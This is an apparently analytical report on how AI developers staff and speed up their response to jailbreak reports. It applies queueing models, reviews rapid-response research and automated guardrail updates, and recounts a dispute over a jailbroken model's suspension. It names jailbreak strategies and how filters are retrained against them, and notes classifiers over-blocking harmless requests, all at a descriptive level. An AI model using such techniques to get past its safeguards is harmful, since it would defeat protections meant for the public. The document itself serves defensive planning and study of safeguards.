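Daw, Hampshire and Pender studied remote operators who help driverless cars. In the system they modelled, when a car meets an uncertain situation, software simulates many possible futures, and a different person decides what the car should do in each. One car can therefore create hundreds of small jobs at once.

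They found that when batches are large, staffing has to grow in proportion to batch size. If the same number of batches arrive but each is twice as large, the centre needs twice as many people, including twice the safety margin. More frequent batches require a smaller increase in staff. They estimate that Los Angeles has 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis but would need only 1.8 times as many operators.

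In the staffing example, an average of two batches of five jobs are in progress, and the normal approximation gives a staff of 19 people. The average number of jobs in progress can double from 10 to 20 in several ways.

| How the work doubles | People needed under the normal approximation |
|---|---|
| From single arrivals to twice as many single arrivals | From 16 to 28 |
| From batches of five to twice as many batches of five | From 19 to 33 |
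| From batches of five to the same number of batches of ten | From 19 to 38 |

Independent batches partly cancel out, because one is often finishing as another arrives. But all the reports in a batch arrive together, so larger batches cause larger surges. Daw and colleagues show that a team will always be understaffed if it makes the common mistake of counting a hundred batches of five as five hundred separate arrivals and applying the ordinary square-root rule.

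They also warn that the normal approximation may fail when few batches are in progress at once. A safeguards team will probably have few in progress, so it should use the exact calculation or simulate the queue.

Jobs in the same batch may also take similar amounts of time, for instance because all five reports concern an unfamiliar weakness. Daw and colleagues simulated several forms of this dependence and found that some made the number of open jobs vary noticeably more. In the extreme case, where all five jobs take exactly the same time, the variance in the staffing example rises from 30 to 50 and the normal approximation gives 22 people instead of 19.

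### Contagious arrivals

When one discovery triggers others, the reports arrive in quick succession, though not all at once. If the follow-on reports come within a day or two, the queue is almost the same as if they had come in a batch. At a branching ratio of 0.5, where each discovery directly triggers 0.5 others on average, the long-run index is 4, and the single team's average latency would rise from 10 days to as much as 25. If the follow-on reports come more slowly, the team can fix some before the others arrive.

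No exact formula is available for a limited team in this case, so Chen and Hong used simulation in *Steady-State Analysis and Online Learning for Queues with Hawkes Arrivals* (2023). They modelled a single server and looked for the working speed that minimised the combined cost of capacity and waiting work. They held the average at two arrivals per unit of time and varied only the branching ratio.

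They reran each experiment after shuffling the gaps between arrivals. Shuffling keeps the same gaps but removes the tendency of short ones to follow each other. Comparing the original and shuffled results separates the effect of uneven gaps from the effect of their order.

| Branching ratio | Best capacity, contagious arrivals | Best capacity, same gaps shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Poisson) | 2.61 | 2.61 |
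| 0.3 | 2.72 | 2.66 |
| 0.5 | 2.90 | 2.74 |
| 0.7 | 3.27 | 2.87 |
| 0.9 | 4.62 | 3.40 |

At a branching ratio of 0.9, the best capacity was 77% higher than for Poisson arrivals. Shuffling the gaps between reports removed about three fifths of that increase. A developer that records the gaps but ignores their order would therefore fail to plan for most of the extra capacity it needs.

The effect is much smaller at moderate branching ratios. At 0.5, the best capacity was only 11% higher than for Poisson arrivals. If jailbreaks had branching ratios like those estimated for cyber attacks in 2021 (0.36 to 0.61), the increase in this model would be roughly 5% to 17%, which many teams could handle. These percentages depend on the costs that Chen and Hong chose. They set the cost of capacity low enough that, even with Poisson arrivals, a server at the best capacity was idle 23% of the time. A developer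 with less spare capacity would have longer queues.

The capacities also measure the speed of one server, so they do not translate directly into headcount. A server with 77% more capacity finishes each job in a little over half the time, whereas a safeguards team with 77% more people works on more reports at once but may take as long as before to resolve a difficult one.

Chen and Hong then tested whether the square-root rule still holds for contagious arrivals. They kept the background rate of independent arrivals at 1 and raised the branching ratio, so all the growth in the total arrival rate came from contagion. They also used a different cost formula, so the capacities are not comparable with those above. If the rule held, the spare capacity divided by the square root of the total arrival rate would stay roughly constant.

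| Average arrival rate | Branching ratio | Best capacity | Spare capacity ÷ √rate | Same ratio after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.800 | 6.16 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.960 | 33.6 | 1.72 | 0.34 |
| 65 | 0.985 | 95.7 | 3.81 | 0.35 |
| 105 | 0.991 | 166.4 | 5.99 | 0.35 |

The ratio did stay constant for the shuffled arrivals, but it rose more than tenfold for the contagious ones. At the highest rate, the best capacity for the contagious arrivals was about 50% above that for the shuffled ones. The number of families of related arrivals stayed the same, while the average family grew from 5 arrivals to 105. The experiment therefore resembles the driverless-car case in which batches get larger without becoming more frequent.

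A square-root rule with a larger β should still work if a developer receives more reports because more people are searching independently, since families stay the same size. But if reports increase because each published technique now leads to more variants, the rule will leave the developer increasingly short of capacity. Chen and Hong found this only by simulation, and they leave the choice of a replacement rule to later work.

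Their search method is based on a result that a developer could use without estimating the branching ratio. They proved that the reduction in average unfinished work from a little extra capacity equals the average time since the queue was last empty. A team that has not cleared its queue since March would therefore gain much more from extra capacity than one that was idle yesterday. A few months of observation would give only a rough estimate of that average, whereas Chen and Hong's runs each involved around 60,000 simulated arrivals.

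### Standing staff, borrowed staff and automation

The most reliable way to prepare for clusters is to employ enough permanent staff to handle them, because they know the systems and can start on the first day of a surge. The main disadvantages are the expense of paying people who have nothing urgent to do for much of the year and the pressure to cut their number after a quiet spell. Developers can give them useful work that they can interrupt, such as searching for jailbreaks, but the jailbreaks they find add to the reports that need handling.

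Permanent staff are also not always available. *Queues with Rechargeable Servers* (2026) models delivery drones that sometimes need charging after a job. The minimum number of drones, before any safety margin, is the average number in use plus the average number charging. People who have just finished an urgent fix also need time to write it up and rest. If five reports arrive a day and each fix is followed by half a day of write-up and rest, an average of 2.5 people are unavailable, and the minimum rises from 10 to 12.5 people. During a surge, more people will be unavailable because more are finishing fixes.

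Borrowed staff cost less because they have other work between surges, but they tend to arrive late and work more slowly at first. If the single team starts with an empty queue and receives a batch of five, it would clear the batch in ten days. A borrowed engineer who works half as fast as the team and arrives after a week would shorten this by only one day, while one who arrived the next morning would save three. For a batch of twenty, the engineer who arrives after a week would save 11 days out of 40. Borrowing therefore works best for large surges, or ones a developer can predict, such as those that follow its own model launches. It fails when the lending team is busy for the same reason.

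*Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) extends the square-root rule to workers who work at different speeds. A developer should count an engineer who works at half speed as half a person, or perhaps less if an expert has to check the work.

Automation speeds up every fix, including those in a surge. If a tool cuts the average fix time from two days to one and a half, the single team's average latency falls from 10 days to 3.75 for single arrivals, and from 30 to about 11 for batches of five. Cutting fix time by a quarter reduces latency by more than 60% because the team was close to full utilisation.

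This sensitivity also makes depending on the tool risky. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models doctors who can either confirm an AI system's diagnosis or make a slower one of their own. Near full capacity, small changes in how often they switch between the two cause disproportionately large changes in patients' waits, and a larger staff does not remove this effect.

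A safeguards team could have a similar problem. After introducing the tool, the developer might open a new bounty programme that raises the flow to 0.5 reports a day. Utilisation would then be 0.75, which seems safe. But if a batch of jailbreaks exploits an unfamiliar weakness that the tool can't handle, fixes take two days again and utilisation reaches 1. If that continues, the backlog will grow without limit. New search methods are especially likely to cause this, since they can produce many unfamiliar jailbreaks at once. Automation also helps little unless it speeds up the slowest step.

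### Triage by severity

Triage means working on the most serious reports first. It adds no capacity, so the less serious ones wait longer. Suppose that a fifth of reports are severe, that severe and minor reports take equally long to fix, and that the team interrupts minor work whenever a severe report arrives.

Severe reports then wait only for other severe reports. They take up 16% of the team's time, so the earlier formula applies to them with a utilisation of 0.16 instead of 0.8. Triage doesn't change the total number of open reports, and this determines the latency of the minor ones.

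| | Single arrivals | Batches of five, severity independent within each batch | Batches of five, each all severe or all minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe reports | 2.4 days | 3.3 days | 7.1 days |
| Minor reports | 11.9 days | 36.7 days | 35.7 days |
| All reports | 10 days | 30 days | 30 days |

When reports arrive in batches of five, triage would cut the average time a severe report stays open from 30 days to about a week at most. No affordable increase in staff would have such a large effect, so every developer should do some form of triage.

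Handling severe reports first works less well when they arrive together, as they may after the launch of a model with new and dangerous skills. It also helps much less when too many reports count as severe. If half the reports count as severe, and each batch is all severe or all minor, severe reports take 10 days and minor ones 50. A finder who wants a quick response or a larger bounty has a reason to exaggerate, so the developer needs to make its own severity ratings.

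If an expert on the team spends a tenth of a day rating each report, utilisation rises from 0.8 to 0.84, and average latency rises from 10 to about 13 days for single arrivals and from 30 to about 39 days for batches of five. Someone outside the team could do a quick first check instead, which would avoid this delay but probably lead to more mistakes.

A severe report that staff wrongly label as minor could wait more than a month. Correctly labelled minor reports may also pose a risk while they wait, since attackers can combine individual jailbreaks, as two teams did in Anthropic's public challenge. A developer could limit these risks by raising a report's priority as it ages, or by checking whether the open minor reports would be dangerous together.

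### When the arrival rate itself changes

All these averages assume that reports keep arriving at the same long-run rate. One could object that this assumption makes them nearly useless. A queueing model fitted to Microsoft's security advisories in early 2026 would not have predicted the surge that autumn. AI developers release new models every few months, and each release may change both how many reports arrive and how hard the reported problems are to fix.

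Queues approach their long-run averages slowly, which strengthens the objection. For the single team at a utilisation of 0.8, the effect of an unusually long or short queue fades over about six months. Chen and Hong proved that queues with contagious arrivals also approach their long-run behaviour exponentially fast, but this can still take months. The rate may have changed again by the time the average latency settles at 10 or 30 days.

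More elaborate models can help a little. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) adapts the square-root rule to demand that is more volatile than planners expected. But the public record of jailbreaks is too short to estimate the volatility this correction requires.

A developer can instead use stress scenarios. It picks a plausible surge, then works out how large the backlog would become and how long the team would take to clear it. It doesn't need to estimate how likely the surge is. In the table, the team normally receives 0.4 reports a day, and the backlog excludes the usual queue.

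| Scenario | Team that fixes 0.5 reports a day | Team that fixes 0.7 reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| Five extra reports in one day | Clears them in 50 days | Clears them in 17 days |
| Twice as many reports for 30 days | Backlog of 9, cleared in another 90 days | Backlog of 3, cleared in another 10 days |
| Another incident occupies the team for two weeks | Backlog of 5.6, cleared in another 56 days | Backlog of 5.6, cleared in another 19 days |
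| A lasting rise to 0.6 reports a day | Backlog grows by 3 a month without limit | Keeps up, at a utilisation of 0.86 |

How fast a team recovers depends on its spare capacity, which is the number of reports it can fix each day minus the number that normally arrive. The first team's spare capacity is 0.1 reports a day and the second's is 0.3, so 40% more total capacity makes recovery three times as fast. The first team takes three months to recover from one bad month, so a developer with that capacity might never clear its queue if it launches models more often than every three months.

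These figures leave out random variation, so some surges will take longer to clear. They also assume that delay doesn't create more work, but a finder who loses patience may publish the jailbreak, which could lead others to find and report variants. In many other queues, people who lose patience leave, which shortens the queue.

The weak point of this approach is that a developer can choose scenarios it knows it will pass. Basing scenarios on dated events offers some protection. A developer could be asked how it would have handled the reports of June 2026, or how it would have handled them if they had arrived in the same fortnight as the unsanctioned actions that the AI Security Institute disclosed in August.

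It could also increase the surge until the team fails. If the first team has its usual four open reports when a batch arrives, it can fix 11 new reports within 30 days on average, but not 12. Outsiders can then ask whether a model launch or a new search method could produce 12.

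## When one fix closes many reports

In the queueing calculations, every report needed its own fix, but one fix may close several reports from the same family. Suppose five reports arrive on the same day and each fix takes two days. The team can close all five in two days if they share a fix, but has ten days of work if they need separate fixes.

The difference is even larger when earlier work is still waiting. The single team in the earlier example received a batch of five reports every 12.5 days on average and took 30 days to close a typical report. In the table, those reports stay the same and only the number of fixes each batch needs changes. The table assumes each fix closes about the same number of reports.

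| Fixes needed per batch of five | Work per batch | Utilisation | Average latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 days | 0.16 | 2.4 days |
| 2 | 4 days | 0.32 | 4.4 days |
| 3 | 6 days | 0.48 | 7.7 days |
| 4 | 8 days | 0.64 | 13.9 days |
| 5 | 10 days | 0.80 | 30 days |

A manager who plans for two fixes per batch and gets four will see latency triple, even if the reports arrive exactly as forecast.

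One fix saves work when reports share a weakness, whether or not they arrive together. If five such reports arrived over several months, the first would lead to a fix and the other four would need only a quick check that the fix covers them.

### Correlated reports and correlated repairs

Reports are correlated if they tend to arrive together, and repairs are correlated if the same fix tends to close several reports. Either can happen without the other, but the cause of a cluster of reports gives some indication of whether one fix will close many of them.

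Contagion often produces reports that share a fix, because people adapt techniques they have read about. In a Hawkes model with a branching ratio of 0.5, for example, the reports have a long-run index of dispersion of 4. If one fix closes the original jailbreak and everything that descends from it, the team needs only one fix per original discovery. Original discoveries arrive as a Poisson process in this model, with an index of 1, so the repair work would not be clustered even though the reports are. In practice some descendants will need more work, since people also adapt jailbreaks to get past a fix.

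Reports that arrive together because of a common cause are less likely to share a fix. A model launch draws testers who work separately and may find unrelated weaknesses, in which case the repair work arrives in a burst too. The jailbreaks found by a new search method may all exploit one weakness in a classifier, so one fix could close them all, but an attacker can run the search again after each fix.

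A fix at one company also doesn't close reports at another. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) warned of two jailbreaks that affected several AI services. A shared register could list these as two weaknesses, but each company still had to repair its own safeguards.

### Rapid response, step by step

In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed a five-step procedure called rapid response as an alternative to building safeguards that nobody can break. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release.

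1. The developer observes one or more successful attacks, through reports or by checking past conversations.
2. A language model generates many variants, which apply the same approach to other harmful requests.
3. Engineers combine the variants with harmless requests and use them to train a classifier or adjust another kind of filter.
4. They test the result on attacks it has not seen, including deliberately altered ones, and on harmless requests.
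5. They deploy the fix and keep watching for attacks that get past it.

To measure how well this works, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, with six attack strategies: Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, PAIR, ReNeLLM, Crescendo and Cipher. Together, these exploit the trouble models have with reworded requests, misleading context, long conversations and coded text. They attacked three language models, each behind the same input filter, and compared five ways of responding.

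| Defence | How it responds | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | Trains the existing input filter on the variants | Best overall, including on altered attacks |
| Text patterns | Blocks any request that matches a pattern written for a known attack | Strong after one example, much weaker on altered attacks |
| Similarity classifier | Compares numerical representations of requests | Much weaker on altered attacks |
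| Examples for the filter | Shows the filter the five most similar known attacks | Lost less of its effect on altered attacks |
| Added reminder | Appends text that reminds the model of its principles | Sometimes better on altered attacks, but gained little from more variants |

With one example of each strategy, the retrained filter and the text patterns each cut the success rate of similar attacks more than fifteenfold. The defences generally improved with more examples. When the retrained filter had one example per strategy, the success rate across familiar and altered attacks fell from 12% with no generated variants to about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts at generating variants per strategy. The second to fifth reports from a family may therefore add little that a language model could not have generated from the first.

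The researchers also trained the filter on all the strategies at once. One training run can therefore cover reports of different weaknesses, though staff still have to understand and check each report.

All five defences made the models refuse more harmless requests. The retrained filter caused the smallest increase, and Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. But the test was probably too easy, because its harmless requests came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, also used in training, whose compilers had removed inappropriate content. Such a collection contains few of the borderline questions that a filter is most likely to block by mistake. The extra false positives were easy to see in Anthropic's 2025 test, which used advanced biology questions.

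### Filters that keep learning

Most filters still don't learn after deployment. *DARWIN* (2026) lists six leading families of guard models, all trained on fixed datasets and static once deployed. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured the consequences using ten months of data from 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

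Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3% at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. This worked as well as retraining with correct labels for every request, because most new jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones for the detector to recognise.

The result may not hold for jailbreaks that change faster. About three quarters of the jailbreaks in the data were simulated daily samples from only 76 prompts, so many of the same ones recurred. When Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful ones. A second system, which checked whether a suspicious prompt unlocked several kinds of harm, caught 51% and 79%. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, so the researchers suggest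 using it to alert analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

### A guardrail that updates itself in production

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of rapid response in a commercial product. The product is a guardrail from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs some of the researchers. It is a small language model that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. Since April 2026, a largely automated system has produced most of its updates.

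Two kinds of failure can start an update. One is a new jailbreak technique, which Sangfor's security staff find through customers, their own tests, research papers or online forums. They write a description and supply at least thirty examples. The other is a harmful topic the guardrail has never learned to recognise. Customers often report these topics, but software also looks for groups of at least thirty conversations whose meaning differs from the training data, and staff decide whether each group is a real threat.

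The second trigger catches failures that a search for strange-looking prompts would miss. The researchers compared their system with *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which adapts when it detects unusual inputs. *AdaptiveGuard* never reacted to two kinds of misinformation because the requests looked ordinary.

Once staff confirm a failure, three AI agents work on a fix. The first generates about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. The second checks the labels and keeps mainly the examples that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about. The third trains a new version of the guardrail and scores it out of 100, with deductions for both missed attacks and false alarms. The new version is ready to deploy if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90, the first agent generates new data. Otherwise, the third agent gives the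 new version extra training. After two failures, people take over.

Staff spend about two hours on each threat, and the whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the generating models handled poorly.

These figures imply a large change in response capacity. Sangfor's staff had previously managed three or four threats a month, so fifteen in two months would have left a backlog of at least seven. Even at 24 hours each, fifteen updates would keep the automated system busy for only about a quarter of that time. (Some of the fifteen may be threats that the old process would never have noticed.)

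A developer of frontier models should not expect to match these times. They exclude the wait for thirty examples to appear and the final release review, which Ming and colleagues name as one of the things that now limit speed. The guardrail handles only single exchanges, and three of the six threats they describe in detail are new harmful topics, not jailbreaks. The standard for calling a threat "closed" is also modest. After its update, the guardrail caught 97.7% of harmful role-play requests. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of success, an attacker who tried thirty times would have about an even chance of getting at least one request through. Account bans would make that harder, but a developer worried about weapons might not consider the problem fixed.

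### When a shared fix is not enough

A fix that covers a family's known members may fail on the next one. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer responds could design jailbreaks to get around that method. Trying a shared fix first is still usually worthwhile. In the example with five reports, a failed attempt takes two days and leaves ten days of separate work. If the shared fix works with probability p, the expected work is 2 + 10(1 − p) days, which is less than ten whenever p is above 20%. But if the attempt fails, the last report waits twelve days, which matters to a developer that has promised a ten-day limit.

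Some weaknesses require changes to the model itself. Piet and colleagues describe retraining a frontier model as expensive and slow, and say that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Five reports that share such a weakness need only one fix, but if that fix takes six weeks, the cluster is still a lot of work. The developer may also build a temporary classifier in the meantime, which adds a second task for the same weakness.

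Retraining can become routine for a particular product. In December 2025 OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser after its automated testing found a new class of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an agent reads. The update included a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. ITPro reports that OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed.

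Fixes can also interfere with one another. Sangfor's system guards against this by training each version from the original model on all the data it has kept so far. The five-point rule compares each version only with the previous one, so on its own it could let small losses add up over several updates. After the sixth update, though, no earlier threat scored more than 0.6 points below its result when the system first dealt with it.

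The rule can't detect damage to defences against threats that nobody has identified yet. During the fifth update, extra training improved the guardrail's scores on all five threats it had learned, but its score on requests disguised in mathematical notation, which became the target of the sixth update, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. Fixing one family may therefore make another easier to exploit, and the resulting report will look like an independent discovery.

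Fixes can also block harmless requests, and these false positives can accumulate. Peng and colleagues' filter blocks any request that matches one of its text patterns, so each new pattern can only add to the harmless requests blocked. If twenty fixes each block a different 0.05% of harmless requests, together they block 1%. With a single classifier, engineers can adjust the threshold after each update to keep the share of harmless requests blocked constant, as Peng and colleagues did, but the classifier may then miss more attacks.

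A fast fix doesn't have to increase false positives. Sangfor's guardrail wrongly blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests before its role-play update and 1.7% afterwards. The false positive rate also depended heavily on the choice of training examples. For gambling, it was 1.5% with the system's usual selection, which keeps more of the easy examples on the side where the guardrail is already strong. Keeping more of them on the weak side instead raised it to 8%.

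Fixes like the Fable 5 classifier can block ordinary coding work, and correcting these false positives also takes staff time. Suppose every two-day fix later needs half a day of adjustment. The single team, which was busy 80% of the time, would then be busy all the time, and its backlog would grow without limit.

### Can developers fix jailbreaks quickly?

Google has given a reason to doubt that one fix can close many jailbreak reports. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company left jailbreaks out of the programme it announced in October 2025 and asked users to report them through its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's view that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of them.

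The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Blocking a known family of attacks can take hours or days, as the results from Anthropic and Sangfor show. Building a model without such weaknesses is a long-term project that nobody has completed. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying both that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the company is optimistic about a rapid response loop.

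Google's premise therefore doesn't justify its conclusion. If new weaknesses will keep appearing for years, a developer has more reason to collect examples quickly, because rapid response can't start without them. Google's product forms could in principle supply some examples, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the forms offered no way to describe the method behind a jailbreak, and that the feedback button didn't confirm that anyone had received the report.

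A fast response is also not always enough. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers. If a single answer could cause a disaster, even a fix made within two hours might come too late.

### Measuring reports and fixes

To plan its response capacity, a developer needs to measure how reports cluster and how many fixes each cluster needs. The second measurement takes fairly little work. After building a fix, engineers can rerun every open report against it and record which ones it closes. They should repeat the test a few weeks later with new variants, because a fix that closed five reports on its first day may fail against them.

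The developer should record how many fixes each batch needs, not just the average. If half of all batches of five reports needed one fix and the other half needed five, the average would be three, but the single team's average latency would be 8.9 days per report, compared with 7.7 if every batch needed exactly three. The developer should also record how long each fix takes, so that a week of classifier updates doesn't look like the same amount of work as a week in which one weakness requires a new model.

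## How labs organise and staff their response

No leading AI developer appears to have published the figures an outsider would need to work out its response capacity: how many people handle jailbreak reports, how many reports arrive, and how long fixes take. Anthropic has disclosed the most, but mainly targets and a few facts about staffing.

### Targets and staffing

Anthropic set its response targets in May 2025 for safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It estimated it could often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives a looser target of "within days to weeks", depending on the threat. The company also promised to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days if it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its case for the safeguards. It does not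 seem to have published when it received and fixed a series of jailbreaks, so outsiders can't tell how often it fixes one within ten days.

Anthropic announced that it had doubled its safeguards staff before Fable 5's launch by transferring people from other teams. It did not say how many people it started with or how long the transfers would last. The staff could have grown from 10 people to 20 or from 100 to 200.

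On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and probably five or six once they take holidays. Such a team can read a report sent on Friday evening without waiting until Monday. But the fix will take as long as before unless the engineers who build it are also on call.

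OpenAI has published more about the computing power it uses than about its staff. It used 700,000 processor-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to about 970 processors running for a month. It plans to keep searching automatically while the model is in use, and to reproduce, mitigate and retest the jailbreaks that people report, but gives no time limit. In July it introduced GPT-Red, an internal model that looks for weaknesses in its other systems. *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection. Automated search can find weaknesses before outsiders do, but people still have to deal with the findings.

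Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear not to have published any response-time targets, staffing levels or latency figures for jailbreaks. The same seems true of the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Sangfor has published update times, but only for its guardrail product.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best public test of a developer's response capacity is the Amazon report on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The week before, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source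 close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government the launch date several times and met no objection.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within two days of the launch and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, which he did that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

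Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called officials that evening or the next morning. The six companies may have been reporting a single discovery rather than a burst of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company understood that the government had received a single potential jailbreak. By contrast, Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* attributes the discovery to all six companies. If the other five were passing on Amazon's finding, the engineers had one jailbreak to fix, and any officials who treated the calls as independent confirmation overestimated the evidence.

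At about 1 p.m. on Friday, Washington time, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to meet a demand. Herrera and Nolan report that the demand was to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, but Anthropic's source told Axios that it was simply to withdraw them. Anthropic could hardly have fixed the jailbreak in that time, because training and evaluating a new classifier alone took at least 90 minutes in its 2025 test.

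The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and they were offline by about 10 p.m. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model in under five hours, much faster than it can expect to fix one. But withdrawal also cuts off every legitimate user, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5.

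### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration's account comes mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to the president, and from unnamed officials. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a post by Sacks. Anthropic's account comes from its own statements and from sources close to the company.

| Point in dispute | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
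|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak unlocked | The full hacking abilities of Mythos | Routine defensive work on a few simple flaws, with one demonstration of an exploit |
| How serious it was | Serious, because it let users operate a cyberweapon | Minor, because it was narrow and unlikely to cause harm |
| How other models compare | They fall below the level of danger that Mythos reached | Weaker public models could do the same tasks |
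| What evidence Anthropic received | A warning about a jailbreak found by a trusted partner | Verbal evidence only, and an order without specifics |
| Whether Anthropic refused to act | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | It never refused to fix anything |

Anthropic's technical case is better supported. The company named eight other models, from three developers, that could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted, though Anthropic had shown her the report. The administration has published no evidence that the technique unlocked everything Mythos could do.

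But Anthropic and the officials were partly answering different questions. Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers had obtained with what other models could produce, while officials worried about what else an attacker might obtain the same way. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report.

The dispute over whether Anthropic refused to repair the safeguards is harder to resolve. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and it did not do so voluntarily, but that doesn't show that it refused to make repairs. An official told Fox Business that Amodei had been out of reach at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

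### How much of the delay was repair

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak between 9 and 11 June, and Fable 5 returned with a new classifier on 1 July. The patch latency was 20 to 22 days, compared with 19 days from the export controls to Fable 5's return. Anthropic has not said when it finished the classifier, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much of that time passed before it was ready.

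| Date | Event | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9–11 June | Amazon finds the jailbreak and tells Anthropic | Intake |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls; Anthropic suspends both models | Dispute over evidence |
| 14–16 June | Senior technical staff meet officials in Washington; talks stall | Evidence and negotiation |
| 18 June | News emerges of work on a deal and a shared way to judge jailbreaks | Negotiation |
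| 26 June | The government lets selected partners use Mythos 5 again | Negotiation |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Approval |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | Deployment |
| Not published | Anthropic finishes the classifier; government testers examine it | Repair and testing |

If the repair took no longer than Anthropic's ten-day estimate, at least half of the delay was spent on something else. The two-week loss of access to Mythos 5 also suggests another cause. The new classifier blocked a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards by design, so its selected users didn't need a jailbreak to get the help they restricted. A missing Fable 5 classifier can therefore hardly explain why those users lost access.

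Anthropic had already said on the evening of 12 June, without waiting for its own severity tests, that other public models could find the same flaws. The disagreement continued for two more weeks because the two sides had no agreed standard for judging severity. Wingrove and Metz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

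Some of the delay may have had little to do with the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch. That push followed a dispute over which foreign companies could use Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware, the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

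More engineers probably would not have shortened this episode much. The negotiations may even have slowed the repair, because they took up senior technical staff. Meetings took place every day, according to Fox Business, and Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met the commerce secretary. Amodei took a less active part, and people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this helped reduce friction.

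The settlement may make the next dispute shorter. Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify it of significant jailbreaks. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong financial reason to avoid another shutdown.

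### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return proposes a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

| Axis | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, with severe consequences if misused |
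| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works at the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

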